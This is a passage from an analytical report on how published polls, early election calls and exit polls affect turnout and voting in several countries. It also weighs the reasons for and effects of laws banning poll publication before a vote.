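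How people receive the information may matter too. A phone call or letter reaches one person or household, whereas a national poll reaches everyone at once. People may talk about the poll, urge their friends to vote or expect others to ask whether they voted. Bursztyn and colleagues think such social motives may be part of the explanation, because a single vote is very unlikely to decide a Swiss referendum, though they also suggest that people may misjudge that chance. Their newspaper test can't separate the effects of reading about a poll and discussing it. Researchers could separate them by informing everyone in some randomly chosen towns and only scattered individuals in others.

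The setting could also make a difference. When the Swiss poll comes out, many people have a ballot at home that they can fill in and post the same day, so the burden of voting (C in Riker and Ordeshook's formula) is small. Fewer than half of eligible people vote in a typical referendum, so many may need only a small reason to take part. An American who has to travel to a polling station may need a stronger one. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the same poll in both settings.

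Shared information and imprecision are probably enough to explain most of the conflict. If the other two explanations are also correct, both sets of results could be right. The Swiss numbers would then be a poor guide to what happens when one person gets a forecast, or when voting is less convenient.

### Which side gains

Bursztyn and colleagues found that close polls in Switzerland also helped the trailing side. They could not see how individuals voted, so they estimated each municipality's support for that side from its previous vote for the parties that backed that side.

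They then compared municipalities with more and less of this support. When a poll was one standard deviation closer, turnout rose by about a quarter of a point more in a municipality with 20 points more support for these parties, though this difference could be due to chance. The trailing side's vote share also rose by about 1.3 points more there, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this an underdog effect, but sympathy for the weaker side seems an unlikely cause, because the trailing side did better when the poll showed it just behind than when the poll showed it far behind. Its supporters may have turned out because they thought they could still win. This result differs from Orkin's experiment, where people responded to their party being just ahead, and from Agranov's laboratory elections, where supporters of the leading side voted more.

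Turnout alone can't explain the trailing side's gain. Average turnout is about 47%, so an extra quarter of a point of turnout would add only about 0.3 points to the trailing side's share, even if every additional voter supported it. The rest of the 1.3-point gain would have to come from people switching sides, from the leading side's supporters staying at home, or from other differences between close and lopsided votes. For example, people may follow their party's advice more closely on the divisive questions that produce close polls. For turnout, the daily data from Geneva allow a comparison before and after a poll, which guards against such differences, but there is no such comparison for vote shares.

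### Referendums that might have gone the other way

Bursztyn and colleagues used these estimates to simulate 57 votes with different polls. In one scenario, every poll had the same leader as in reality but an average split of 61% to 39%. In the other, every poll was one standard deviation closer than it really was, up to a tie. Seven results changed:

| Vote | Simulated poll | Yes in real poll | Yes in real vote | Yes in simulation |
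|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of asylum, 2002 | Average split | 53.8% | 49.9% | 54.5% |
| Mass immigration, 2014 | Average split | 46.2% | 50.3% | 48.6% |
| Pension reform, 2017 | Average split | 53.7% | 47.3% | 50.2% |
| Army law, 2001 | Closer | 59.5% | 51.0% | 48.7% |
| Corporate tax reform, 2008 | Closer | 59.7% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| Expulsion of foreign criminals, 2010 | Closer | 55.7% | 52.9% | 50.0% (just under half) |
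| Limits on second homes, 2012 | Closer | 58.4% | 50.6% | 47.2% |

In the first three votes, the side that was behind in the poll actually won. In the simulation, the race seemed less close, so fewer of that side's supporters turned out and it lost. In the other four votes, the side that was behind lost in reality but won in the simulation, when the poll was closer.

The simulations assume that the poll's closeness caused the whole estimated difference in turnout and vote shares. They also assume that voters would react the same way in every referendum, and that campaigns would not change what they did in response to the new poll. The first scenario can represent a country without polls only if people there would still know which side was ahead and expect a race of average closeness.

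The Geneva turnout figures allow a rough check. If a closer poll brought out an extra 1.2% of the electorate and all of these people backed the trailing side, that side would gain about 2.5 votes for every 100 cast. This would be enough to reverse the five closest of the seven results, but not the votes on pensions or on foreign criminals, where the margins were more than five points. If some of the extra voters supported the leading side, fewer results would change.

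Dividing the change in each simulated result by the change in the poll also gives a value for b, the strength of voters' reaction in the earlier vote-share formula. The values range from about 0.2 to 0.6. They are probably too high because they depend on the vote-share estimates, but all are positive, so an exaggerated lead would partly come true.

The 2017 version of the study instead simulated partisan polling, in which supporters of the losing side saw a poll showing a race one standard deviation closer than the real poll did, while everyone else saw the real poll. In the simulation, the result changed in two referendums.

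### Changing parties in Germany

The Swiss study is mainly about turnout, while Unkelbach and colleagues looked for changes in party choice during the 2021 German federal election campaign. They used a survey with new respondents on each of the last 55 days before the election. For each of the six main parties, they compared the share of respondents who intended to vote for it with its result in polls published the day before.

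The study found no general bandwagon effect. Polls were clearly linked to a party's support the next day only for the Social Democrats. When their poll result was one standard deviation higher, the share of people intending to vote for them was about 1.5 points higher. The Social Democrats gained more in the polls than any other party during those weeks, and took the lead about a month before the election. Falling polls did not seem to speed up the decline of the Christian Democrats or the Greens.

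Rising polls may have attracted voters to the Social Democrats, but if the party was gaining support for other reasons, both the polls and the survey would also have shown it. To distinguish the two, Unkelbach and colleagues compared each day's interviews with polls published the next day, which the interviewees could not have seen. If polls influenced voters, support should usually have been less closely linked to these polls than to earlier ones. The link was weaker for three parties and stronger for the other three, as one would expect by chance. Support for the Social Democrats was also linked to the next day's polls.

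The link for the Social Democrats was stronger among people who had recently seen a poll. This fits a bandwagon effect, but people who notice polls may also hear more of the other news that helps or hurts a party.

The survey could easily have missed small effects. It had only about 96 usable interviews a day, so the Social Democrats' support on any one day had a margin of error of more than seven points. Combining 55 days reduces this problem, but voting intentions for most parties hardly changed from day to day, which left little variation for the polls to explain.

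## Votes cast after the result was known

Even a good poll leaves some doubt about who will win, but almost none is left once news organisations have announced the winner from exit polls or early counts. If forecasts change turnout or votes at all, the effect should be largest among people who have not yet voted by then.

### Early calls in the United States

American television networks have often named the next president while people on the West Coast were still voting. They did so in 1964, when Lyndon Johnson won. *Election-day Broadcasts and Terminal Voting Decisions* (Mendelsohn, 1966) reported two studies of that election that found little effect on turnout or on whom people voted for. Most people already expected Johnson to win, however, so the election was a weak test of whether the broadcasts could change votes.

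The 1980 election looked like a better test case. Polls had suggested a close race between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, but NBC announced Reagan's victory at about 8:15 pm Eastern time, nearly three hours before voting ended on the West Coast. Carter conceded while people there were still voting. Democrats who narrowly lost seats in Congress blamed the networks, and in 1996 a Los Angeles Times article, *Record Low State Voter Turnout Is Predicted*, still referred to "millions of Westerners" who had stayed away from the polls.

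Researchers' estimates ranged from no effect to a drop in turnout of 6% to 12%. The highest estimate came from John Jackson, and *Media Predictions and Voter Turnout in the United States, Election Day 1980* (Jackson, 1984) describes his data. In January 1981, interviewers phoned people who had taken part in a national election survey and asked when they had voted and when they had first heard reports of the result. Official records showed who had voted, but nothing could confirm what people remembered hearing two months earlier.

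Delli Carpini (1984), in *Scooping the Voters?*, avoided the memory problem by using election results. The study compared 190 congressional districts where people were still voting at the time of NBC's announcement with 245 where voting had ended. It measured how much each district's 1980 results differed from its average since 1968. Turnout fell 1.1 points more in the districts that were still voting, and the Democratic vote for president fell 3.1 points more. On the West Coast, where voting went on longest, these differences were 2.1 and 5.5 points. Even among the 15.6 million voters registered in California in 1996, a drop of 2.1 points would be only about 330,000 people.

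These differences may not be due to the announcement. Late districts are mostly further west, so anything that made Carter less popular in the West would look like an effect of the announcement. The independent candidate John Anderson may have been one reason, because votes for candidates outside the two main parties rose most on the West Coast. It was 5:15 pm there when NBC made its announcement, so the whole difference would have had to come from people who had not yet voted. The data also can't separate the effect of NBC's announcement from that of Carter's concession.

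Delli Carpini also estimated that the call gave Republican candidates for Congress a net advantage of 4.7 points, more than the winning margin in 14 districts. A more detailed estimate reduced the 14 districts to about five, four of them won by Republicans. But 1.8 of the 4.7 points came from a rise in the Republican vote that could easily be due to chance, judging by the published standard errors. On the West Coast, the Republican vote for Congress fell slightly more than in the early districts.

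CJR's *Does Calling Count* (2008) cites a 1986 review by Seymour Sudman, who criticised several studies of the 1980 and 1984 elections and stressed how hard it is to separate the effect of exit polls from everything else that happens in an election. *About those claims that the election forecasts hurt the Democrats in November* (2021) notes that people have blamed Democratic losses both on news that the party was losing and on forecasts that it would win. Both explanations could be true if Democrats are unusually sensitive to how close a race looks. The post suggests instead that most of the analysts are probably Democrats, who tend to treat Republican turnout as fixed.

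Republicans also complained in 2000, when the networks wrongly called Florida for Al Gore. Lott (2005), in *The impact of early media election calls on Republican voting rates*, found an unusually large drop in Republican voting in the state's western Panhandle, which is an hour behind the rest of Florida. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee cited two studies that put the loss at 7,500 to 10,000 Republican voters, and gave Lott's estimate as about 3%. However, according to the media watchdog FAIR, the first network made the call only 11 minutes before voting ended in the Panhandle. That is about 1.5% of a 12-hour voting day, so if people arrived at a steady rate, the call could not have reduced turnout by 3% even if everyone who heard it had turned back.

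### France before and after 2005

In the American cases, researchers had to compare places that differed in many ways. France changed its voting days, which let researchers compare the same places with and without early news of the result.

Until 2005, French territories in the Caribbean, South America, the North Atlantic and Polynesia voted on the same Sunday as the mainland. At 8 pm Paris time, television channels announced estimates that were usually within 0.3 points of each candidate's final result. It was then about 2 pm in the Caribbean and 9 am in Polynesia. In 2002, the defeated candidate Lionel Jospin announced his resignation before these territories had voted.

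Morton, Muller and colleagues point out in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015) that the western territories had only about 1.5% of France's voters. In six of the eight presidential rounds from 1981 to 2002, those voters could not have changed the outcome even if they had all voted the same way. The presidency is also the only contest on the ballot in these elections, whereas an American who hears that the presidential race is over can still vote for Congress.

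Since the reform, the western territories have voted on Saturday, before anyone knows the result. France's eastern territories, such as New Caledonia, voted before the mainland results came out both before and after the reform. They can therefore show how turnout might have changed without it:

| Territories | Turnout in 2002 | Turnout in 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 55% | 64% | +9 points |
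| Western | 46% | 65% | +19 points |

Morton and colleagues found that turnout rose by 11 points more in the west, and concluded that knowing the result had kept about 11% of registered voters at home.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that turnout in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. With only nine territories, the 95% interval is wide, from about 3 to 19 points. Other versions of the analysis, which add the mainland and elections back to 1981, give estimates between 6 and 18 points, depending mostly on how they allow for long-term trends.

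Voting on a Saturday might have raised turnout by itself. Morton and colleagues checked this with parliamentary elections, in which mainland results don't reveal who will win a seat overseas. In the simplest comparison, turnout rose by 4 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a rise of 11. When more elections were included, the estimates were between 1 and 3 points, with a standard error of about 3, so Saturday voting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

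They also repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened in 1994, and then as if it had applied to the eastern territories. Neither test produced a significant effect. Leaving out the first round of 2002 gave similar estimates of 9 to 14 points. That year might have been a poor baseline because the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the second round.

### Did French voters follow the winner?

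Morton and colleagues also report that people who knew the result were more likely to vote for the winner. They measure this effect by comparing the leading candidate's margin on the mainland with the same candidate's margin in the western territories, so it is not expressed as a gain in vote share. Before the reform, each extra point of lead on the mainland was associated with 1.18 more points in the west; after the reform, it was associated with 4.04 fewer. They interpret the difference of 5.22 as a bandwagon effect that disappeared when voters no longer knew who had won.

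This evidence is much weaker than the turnout result. With the usual standard errors, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and it depends on just four rounds after the reform. If people had merely stopped following the winner, the link between the two margins should have weakened, and there is no obvious reason for it to reverse so sharply.

The candidates may explain the reversal. In 2007 the conservative Nicolas Sarkozy led both rounds by five or six points, while in 2012 the Socialist François Hollande led both by one to three. If the western territories preferred Hollande to Sarkozy, the winner would have done worse there in the year with the larger national leads, regardless of what voters knew. The data also can't show whether anyone switched candidates, so even a real gain for the winner might have come from the loser's supporters staying at home.

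In a laboratory experiment by Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, people in groups of three voted one after another. Those whose turn came later abstained more often, sometimes even when they could have decided the result, but they didn't ignore their own information to follow earlier voters.

### Queues in Brazil

In 2018, Brazil required 73.6 million voters, half the electorate, to identify themselves by fingerprint. The scanners often failed, and long queues formed. Anyone in line when the polls closed at 5 pm could still vote. Officials began to release the count at 7 pm Brasília time, when polls closed in the westernmost time zone. In the first round, the early figures gave the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro 49%, just short of an outright win. Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party had 26% and Ciro Gomes 12.5%.

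Araújo and Gatto, in *Casting ballots when knowing results*, compared voting machines that closed after 7 pm with all the others. They adjusted for the length of the delay, time zone, turnout, fingerprint failures and voters' age, sex and schooling. The estimated effects on each candidate's share of the vote were:

| Candidate | First round | Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsonaro | +5.69 points | +11.76 points |
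| Haddad | −7.41 points | −12.14 points |
| Gomes | −1.97 points | not in the runoff |

Blank and spoiled votes changed by less than one percentage point, so Haddad's supporters do not seem to have switched to protest votes. In the first round, some of Gomes's supporters could have voted for Bolsonaro strategically, to keep Haddad out. Strategic voting requires at least three candidates, and the runoff had only two, so a switch to Bolsonaro in that round would have to be a bandwagon effect.

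Long queues might also have annoyed people into voting for Bolsonaro, who campaigned against the political system. As a placebo test, Araújo and Gatto looked at machines that closed late but before 7 pm, too early for voters to have seen a count. Bolsonaro did worse on these machines, so waiting alone does not seem to have helped him. But these were 79% of all machines in the first round, and the average national delay was only 17 minutes. The test therefore mostly covers short waits and provides little evidence about people who queued for two hours.

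### Who saw the count

Few Brazilians voted late enough to see any results. In the first round, 8,548 of about 454,000 voting machines (1.9%) closed after 7 pm, although the study's main text gives 1.6%. In the runoff, after officials had fixed many of the problems, 1,084 machines (0.24%) closed that late. Even on these machines, most people may have voted before 7 pm. Nobody knows how many did, because the machines shuffle the votes to keep them secret.

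The first-round machines were in places that favoured Haddad, who received about 1.08 million votes on them to Bolsonaro's 790,000. Bolsonaro's gain of 5.69 points is measured against the share the statistical model predicts, which falls by 0.065 points for every minute of delay, or nearly eight points over two hours. Even with the gain, he would do about two points worse on a machine that closed two hours late than on a similar one that closed on time. If his support actually fell with short delays and then levelled off, the model would show a gain even if nobody reacted to the count.

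A bigger problem is that the runoff estimate seems to depend mostly on one state, Acre. Voting there officially ended at exactly 7 pm Brasília time, so a machine that closed even a minute late counted as exposed. When Araújo and Gatto left out Acre, the estimated gain rose from 11.76 to 49.89 points and its standard error grew tenfold, which suggests that very few exposed machines remained. Acre was also one of Bolsonaro's strongest states, and the model adjusts for time zone but not for state. On the exposed machines, he won 76% of the votes cast for the two candidates, compared with about 55% nationally.

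The estimate is also too large for short delays to explain. The average machine in the runoff recorded 255 voters, so a gain of 11.76 points is about 30 extra votes for Bolsonaro. If a machine closed only a few minutes late, 30 people could hardly have seen the count and changed their minds. The runoff result may therefore mostly reflect Acre's politics, which would also weaken the case against strategic voting.

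The first-round estimate is more robust. It was 6.38 points without Acre and 4.55 points when Araújo and Gatto used only machines with at least one fingerprint problem. The exposed places had also leaned towards Haddad's party in 2014, so they were not already Bolsonaro strongholds. But if a quarter of the voters at each exposed machine saw the count, nearly one in four of those who saw it would have had to switch to Bolsonaro to produce the gain, which is a large share in such a polarised election.

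### Exit polls between phases in India

Indian elections often take place in phases over several weeks. News organisations could publish exit polls between phases until the country banned the practice. From these polls, later voters could learn how others had voted, but not who had won.

In *Learning from Exit Polls in Sequential Elections*, Patnam studied India's 2004 national election. The exit polls that year gave people new information. After the second-phase polls were published, India's main stock index had its biggest one-day fall in three years. Patnam compared people living on either side of boundaries between areas that voted in different phases. Those who voted later were 20% more likely to vote for parties that the exit polls showed gaining ground since the previous election.

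In Patnam's model, voters treat exit polls as evidence of a party's quality, so a poll should change their minds only if its result surprises them. This fits the survey experiments in which rising parties attracted voters more reliably than leading ones.

Chatterjee and Kamal (2019), in *Voting for the Underdog or Jumping on the Bandwagon?*, infer the opposite, that exit polls had been helping underdogs before India's exit-poll ban took effect in February 2010. They compared states that vote in several phases, where exit polls could influence later voters, with states that vote on a single day. After the ban, the winning candidate's vote share rose by about 2.9 points in state elections and 3.5 points in national ones, and most of that gain came from candidates in third place or below.

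The state estimate depends on Bihar, the only one of the four states studied that voted in phases. Anything else that changed there between its two elections, such as the governing alliance's landslide in 2010, could have produced the same result. The estimate was only 0.65 points before adjusting for differences such as population and literacy.

The national comparison counts 2009 as an election with exit polls, but according to Patnam, a ban already applied that year. The comparison therefore mainly measures how 2014 differed from earlier elections. Exit polls in India also forecast how many seats each party would win nationally, while Chatterjee and Kamal looked at the winner in each constituency, who may have belonged to a party that was losing elsewhere. Patnam's comparison of neighbours who voted at different times is more convincing. The turnout results are also inconclusive, since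 turnout rose by about 4.7 points in the state elections after the ban but did not clearly change in the national ones.

### From a known result to an ordinary poll

The drop in French turnout is the most reliable of these findings. A similar drop was very unlikely in Brazil, mainly because the voters who saw the count had already waited in line, while French voters could hear the result at home and decide not to go out. If Brazilians reacted at all, they were more likely to change their vote than to leave. Voting is also compulsory in Brazil, although the fine for not voting is less than a dollar and about a fifth of voters abstain.

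In Riker and Ordeshook's formula, a known result reduces the chance of casting the deciding vote to zero, so people vote only if their sense of duty outweighs the trouble of voting. The 11-point fall in turnout in the French territories is therefore closer to the most that any forecast could reduce turnout there by making votes seem unlikely to matter, and is a poor estimate of what an ordinary poll does. A poll that gives one side 52% three weeks before the vote leaves the race open, and may even raise turnout, as close polls did in Switzerland. Campaigns also have time to respond to it, and voters have time to forget it or see a newer one.

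Voters in the French territories also had almost no power to prove the announcement wrong, because nearly everyone else had already voted. People in Martinique could not make the announced winner of the 1995 runoff lose by staying at home. A poll published three weeks before an election reaches the whole electorate, and the leader can lose if it makes supporters complacent enough to stay at home.

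## Bans on publishing polls before a vote, their reasons and effects

Many governments ban publishing polls before a vote, although researchers have not agreed on what effects polls have. In 2022, 46% of 157 countries had such a ban, according to WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023), two associations of opinion and market researchers that have tracked these laws since 1984. Another 15% had no election polls at all, and 34% had election polls and allowed publication right up to the vote.

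Blackouts are most common in Latin America, where 79% of countries have one, and in Europe, where 65% do, according to Frankovic and Jodice's *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (2024). Half of the Latin American blackouts last a week or more, compared with fewer than one in five of the European ones. In half of the European countries with a blackout, it lasts two or three days, according to ESOMAR's *The Freedom to Conduct and Publish Opinion Polls* (2022). Six countries ban publication for at least 30 days. Tunisia's blackout in 2017 lasted 150 days, according to *Freedom to Conduct Opinion Polls* (Frankovic, Johnson and Stavrakantonaki, 2018).

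In successive surveys, the share of countries with a blackout rose from 20% in 1984 to 45% in 2002 and 55% in 2017, then fell back to about 45%. But the first survey covered only 45 countries, and each later one covered a different set. Among countries in both of the last two surveys, Frankovic and Jodice found little change outside Latin America.

The associations get their figures by asking experts in each country, and the experts seem to make mistakes. Frankovic and colleagues list these blackout lengths, in days, from four editions of the survey:

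| Country | 1996 | 2002 | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 7 | 10 | 0 | unknown |
| Canada | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Israel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for France in 2012 is wrong, because France shortened its blackout in 2002 but did not abolish it. The zero for Switzerland is also wrong, because the country allows no new polls in the last ten days before a vote. The three days listed for Canada in 2012 appear to be a ban that its Supreme Court had struck down in 1998. Some of the smaller differences may depend on whether the expert counted election day.

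### Four laws in 2026

Ecuador banned the publication of new polls from midnight on 19 November 2026, ahead of its local elections on 29 November. Silva (2026), in *Ecuador’s Election Poll Ban Starts Tonight*, estimated the maximum fine at $122,910.

Bulgaria's blackout is much shorter but covers more than polls. Bulgarians voted for a president on 25 October 2026, and the day before was a "day of reflection", a custom that began in 1991. According to the newspaper Duma's *Ден за размисъл* (2026) ("Day of reflection"), campaigning is illegal on both days, and polling companies could not release any results until 8 pm on election day. Amendments from July 2026 set fines of €5,000 to €10,000 for publishing polls too early on election day, and up to €15,000 for a second offence.

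In New Zealand, which voted on 7 November 2026, the blackout lasted 19 hours, from midnight until voting ended. Influencing anyone's vote during those hours is a crime. News outlets and social media users could not comment on the likely result, and nobody could release a poll or interview people outside voting places. The fine can reach 20,000 New Zealand dollars (about US$11,000), according to the Associated Press' *The final day of voting begins in New Zealand's election* (2026).

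Israel makes pollsters and news organisations disclose how they conducted a poll. From 90 days before the 2026 election, they had to send the details to the Central Elections Committee within 96 hours of publishing a poll, or within 24 hours in the last two weeks. According to אטינגר (2026) in *כדי למנוע מניפולציות* ("To prevent manipulation"), on the news site Ynet, the details include the questions, date, method, number of people polled and who ordered the poll. The aim is to let the public check for deception. Disclosure may add to a ban in Israel rather than replace one, since Frankovic and colleagues recorded a five-day blackout there in 2017.

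### A quiet period before voting

The oldest argument for a blackout is that voters need time to decide without hearing what everyone else thinks. The French political scientist Nicolas Sauger described this assumption to the House of Lords committee that published *The politics of polling* (2018). Some supporters also hope that without polls, journalists would write less about who is winning and more about policy.

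Early voting weakens this argument. Two days before New Zealand's 2026 election, more than 1.6 million of the country's 3.8 million registered voters had already voted, during a period when parties were campaigning and anyone could publish a poll. The election-day restrictions did not help these voters, and some analysts in New Zealand call the rules redundant.

A blackout also doesn't stop people from thinking about who will win. They can remember the last poll, look it up (New Zealand's news outlets don't have to remove older political content) or guess from what their friends say. The House of Lords committee heard that voters would still use these expectations, which would be less accurate without polls.

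There is also little evidence that polls crowd out other information. Roy and colleagues first saw a drop in information-seeking in their simulated campaigns, but it mostly disappeared in the later experiments. Bulgaria's rule is at least consistent, because it silences the parties as well. A law that silences only pollsters leaves voters to reflect amid advertisements, speeches and rumours.

### False polls and the Canadian case

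Canada used to ban publishing polls in the last three days of a campaign because a misleading poll released just before a vote could influence people before anyone had time to expose it. Two newspaper companies challenged the ban as a violation of free speech. They lost in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for them, five to three, in *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998).

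The judges disagreed mainly about how much evidence of harm the government needed. Justice Bastarache, who wrote for the majority, accepted that there was a rational connection between the ban and an important aim. But he thought that misleading polls did not harm many voters, and that the government had not explained why it had passed over less intrusive measures. The benefits of the ban were doubtful and the damage to free expression was significant, so the Court declared the whole section of the law void. (The House of Lords report says that the Court cut the ban to 24 hours, but the one-day blackout listed for Canada in 2017 must have come from a later law.)

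Bastarache also objected to the government's view of voters. He called the suggestion that they needed shielding from information "gravely insulting" and described the Canadian voter as "a rational actor who can learn from experience" (quoted in Cameron, 1999, *Horse race of another kind*).

Justice Gonthier, writing for the three dissenters, thought that a ban could make voters better informed, because too many polls would confuse them. He also thought that Parliament did not need scientific proof of harm, and that judges should not overrule it when there was credible evidence on both sides. Cameron, a law professor, welcomed the result but thinks the dissent had the better argument from precedent. In an earlier case, the Court had unanimously agreed that legislatures could strictly control who takes part in election campaigns.

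Later research gives the dissent some support. In an experiment by Boukouras and colleagues, voters hardly learned from experience to discount selected polls. But about half of them had no other information about the candidates' quality, whereas a Canadian voter could compare several polls and draw on weeks of news.

Even if misleading polls do harm, a short blackout is a weak defence against them, because the best way to expose a false poll is to publish a good one. If a false poll comes out an hour before a three-day blackout begins, other pollsters can criticise its methods, but they can't publish results that contradict it until the election is over. Three days may also be far too short to uncover a fraud. Wedgewood did not admit its fraud until more than three months after the invented Michigan poll.

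Long blackouts make it harder to tell good pollsters from bad ones. Claire Durand, then president of WAPOR, argues in her foreword to the report by Frankovic and colleagues that polls from the last days of a campaign are the fairest test of a pollster's methods. If the last legal poll is two weeks old and misses the result, nobody can tell whether the pollster made a mistake or voters changed their minds.

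Disclosure is one of the less intrusive measures a government could try. It lets people keep publishing new polls and gives critics something to check, although a firm that invents its results can also invent a sample. The need for checks is growing. The European Survey Research Association (ESRA, 2026) warned that publishing poor polls in large numbers makes fringe opinions look more influential than they are, and that AI programs that pose as people in surveys make the problem worse.

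In France, a public body called the Commission des sondages checks polls and can publish a correction in the press if one falls below an acceptable standard. It issued seven corrections during the 2012 presidential election and none during the 2017 one. Sauger told the House of Lords committee that the commission was less effective than one might wish and that none of its members was a survey specialist. The committee did not recommend copying it.

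### Equal information

France used to forbid publishing polls in the week before a vote. In 2001 the country's highest court for criminal cases ruled that the ban violated the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, and in 2002 parliament cut it to election day and the day before. Courts elsewhere have shortened bans for similar reasons, according to the House of Lords report.

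The remaining two days are easier to defend as a way to give all voters the same information. An exit poll published on election day can tell evening voters something that morning voters could not have known. Voters in France's western territories also had access to such late information until France moved their voting to Saturday.

Before election day, however, a blackout can make access to information less equal. In many countries, pollsters are still allowed to conduct polls during a blackout, and their clients can read the results. Political parties commission polls in about 90% of the European countries covered by Frankovic and colleagues. A party with a private poll can use it to decide where to spend its last advertising money, or whether to tell its supporters to vote for an ally, while the public has to guess how the race stands. Investors also have a reason to buy polls, since India's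 stock market fell sharply after exit polls in 2004.

A party can also hint at the results of its private polls. It will prefer to mention the favorable ones, and during a blackout voters have no new public polls to compare them with. In Boukouras's experiment, similarly selected polls shifted votes even after the researchers had explained the selection.

### Leaks and betting odds

Voters can often get around a blackout by reading foreign websites. The House of Lords committee found that French-speaking news organisations in Switzerland and Belgium commonly report French exit polls before voting ends. During France's 2017 presidential election, the Associated Press ran a story headed "Polls show French backing Macron" while millions of people had not yet voted, based on reports in the Swiss newspaper *La Tribune de Genève* and two Belgian outlets. Germany has no blackout before election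 day but forbids publishing exit polls until voting ends. In 2009, some German exit-poll figures appeared on Twitter before polls closed.

WAPOR told the committee that a British ban could create a black market in foreign polls, with no guarantee that the pollsters were competent or that the polls were real. Several other witnesses thought social media would make any ban pointless.

A ban on publishing polls can reduce their effect even if some results leak. Early news of the result, announced openly on television, lowered turnout in France's western territories by about 11 points. If a leak had reached only one voter in ten, and those voters had reacted in the same way, turnout would have fallen by about one point. The drawback is that the few who see a leak are probably the people most interested in politics, so they have information that other voters lack.

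Poll bans are harder to apply to prediction markets, because a market price is not a poll. Bulgaria's rule covers the results of opinion surveys, so it may not cover odds. New Zealand's broader rule against commenting on the likely result might cover them. Gambling law can also restrict the markets. In November 2024, Polymarket stopped taking bets from France after the French gambling regulator looked into the site, but people in France could still hear about prices set by gamblers elsewhere.

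Some traders in betting markets may have seen private polls, so a market price can reveal part of what a poll would have shown, but without a sample size or the pollster's name. The price also gives people a win probability. In Westwood's game, lopsided win probabilities discouraged voting, while vote shares had no detectable effect. A blackout that stops polls but leaves betting odds in the news could therefore discourage more voters than the polls would have, though nobody has tested this in a real election.

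### Bandwagons and the British inquiry

Fear of bandwagons motivated many early blackout laws. Durand recalls that politicians in the 1980s worried that polls would lead uninformed citizens to vote for whoever was ahead.

Britain considered a ban after most of its pollsters had misjudged two general elections and the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A House of Lords committee called the evidence for both bandwagon and underdog effects "mixed but weak". It was not convinced by the case for a ban but said this would become stronger if polls kept missing results and journalists kept reporting them misleadingly. Its chairman, Lord Lipsey, said in the UK Parliament's *Time for better oversight of polling and online political communications* (2018) that the industry needed to "get its house in order". The committee recommended that pollsters declare every published election poll to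 the Electoral Commission, which would publish who had paid for it.

Some of the evidence it heard was poor. A group of polling companies said that voters deny that polls influence them, and cited research in which 87% rejected tactical (strategic) voting. People are bad at judging how much a poll has affected them, and the companies had an obvious interest in the answer.

Opponents of bans also tend to make two arguments that are hard to reconcile. They say that polls hardly affect anyone's vote, so a ban would prevent no harm, but also that voters need polls to make good decisions, so a ban would take away something valuable. Frankovic and Jodice, for instance, list strategic voting among the reasons polls matter to democracy, but if polls help people vote strategically, they change votes.

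The two arguments are compatible if polls affect few people, and mostly in ways those people would welcome. That claim is much narrower than either argument alone, and supporting it requires evidence about who changes their vote and why.

In *No, opinion polls shouldn't be banned*, Pack quotes a member of parliament who compared a poll ban to forbidding weather forecasts before a garden party in case they put people off going. The comparison works well for turnout, since guests who know about the rain can make a better decision. But it leaves out the bandwagon effect, because voters who read a poll can change the result it predicts, unlike guests who read a weather forecast.

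### What a blackout changes

A blackout stops new polls, but the last legal poll can keep influencing voters. In the earlier example, a candidate has 52% support and the bandwagon effect is b = 0.3. Suppose the last poll before a ten-day blackout put her at 56%, and she has since lost some support. If voters still believe the old figure, she gets 53.8% of the vote. If pollsters could publish an accurate new forecast, she would get about 52.9%. The blackout therefore doubles her gain from the bandwagon effect, from 0.9 points to 1.8.

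If voters forget the old poll within ten days, her gain falls to zero, as supporters of blackouts hope. The effect of a blackout therefore depends on how long people remember polls, and neither the survey experiments nor the Geneva data show this clearly.

Old polls can do more damage when voters are trying to coordinate. Suppose the last legal poll gives a centrist candidate 18%, so many people who like her plan to vote for someone else. A strong debate then lifts her to 31%. Her supporters would learn from a new poll that she can win, but during a blackout many of them never find out. Parties near the minimum vote share for entering parliament have a similar problem. Judge Salim Joubran, quoted in the Israeli election committee's letter about disclosure, warned that polls could be "fateful" for such parties. An old poll that wrongly puts a party below the minimum could do as much harm as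 a false new one.

Blackouts may also leave people unprepared for the result. Honduras had a 30-day blackout before its 2017 election, which ended in violent protests and accusations of fraud. Frankovic and colleagues suggest that late polls would have warned the public how close the race was. They might have, but people who suspect officials of fraud may not trust pollsters either, and we can't tell from one election what would have happened without the blackout.

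There is very little direct evidence of how blackouts affect votes. Chatterjee and Kamal's study of exit polls in India is one of the few that compare elections before and after a ban, but its results are inconclusive and provide little evidence about ordinary polls.

Researchers could study countries that change their laws. Between 2012 and 2017, Frankovic and colleagues recorded shorter blackouts in 14 countries and longer ones in 23. But more than half of the countries with longer blackouts added only a day or two, and mistakes like the zero for France would make the data show changes that never happened. Such mistakes usually make a real effect look smaller. Governments also don't change these laws at random. A parliament may lengthen a blackout after an election in which the polls were badly wrong, and the next election could differ from the last for many other reasons.

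### When an effect is a harm

Without good studies of blackouts, the case for them depends on the measured effects of polls, and not all of these are harmful. A voter who decides to vote after learning that a race is close has used accurate information to do something she wanted to do. So has a voter who learns that his favourite can't win and chooses between the other two candidates. A ban would prevent both changes, and both voters would probably object.

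A bandwagon effect is harder to judge, because following the majority can be sensible for someone who knows little about the candidates and assumes that other people know more. It is less sensible if those people are following polls too. The effect seems small in realistic settings. In the simulated campaigns, seeing a poll raised the leading party's vote by about one point on average, which could be due to chance.

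Supporters of a ban can correctly reply that a one-point shift is enough to decide a close election, but a blackout can decide one too. In a simulation by Bursztyn and colleagues, the outcomes of three Swiss referendums changed when every poll showed an average split. The simulation depends on strong assumptions, but it suggests that a vote without new polls is not automatically fairer. People would still act on their expectations, which would be less accurate.

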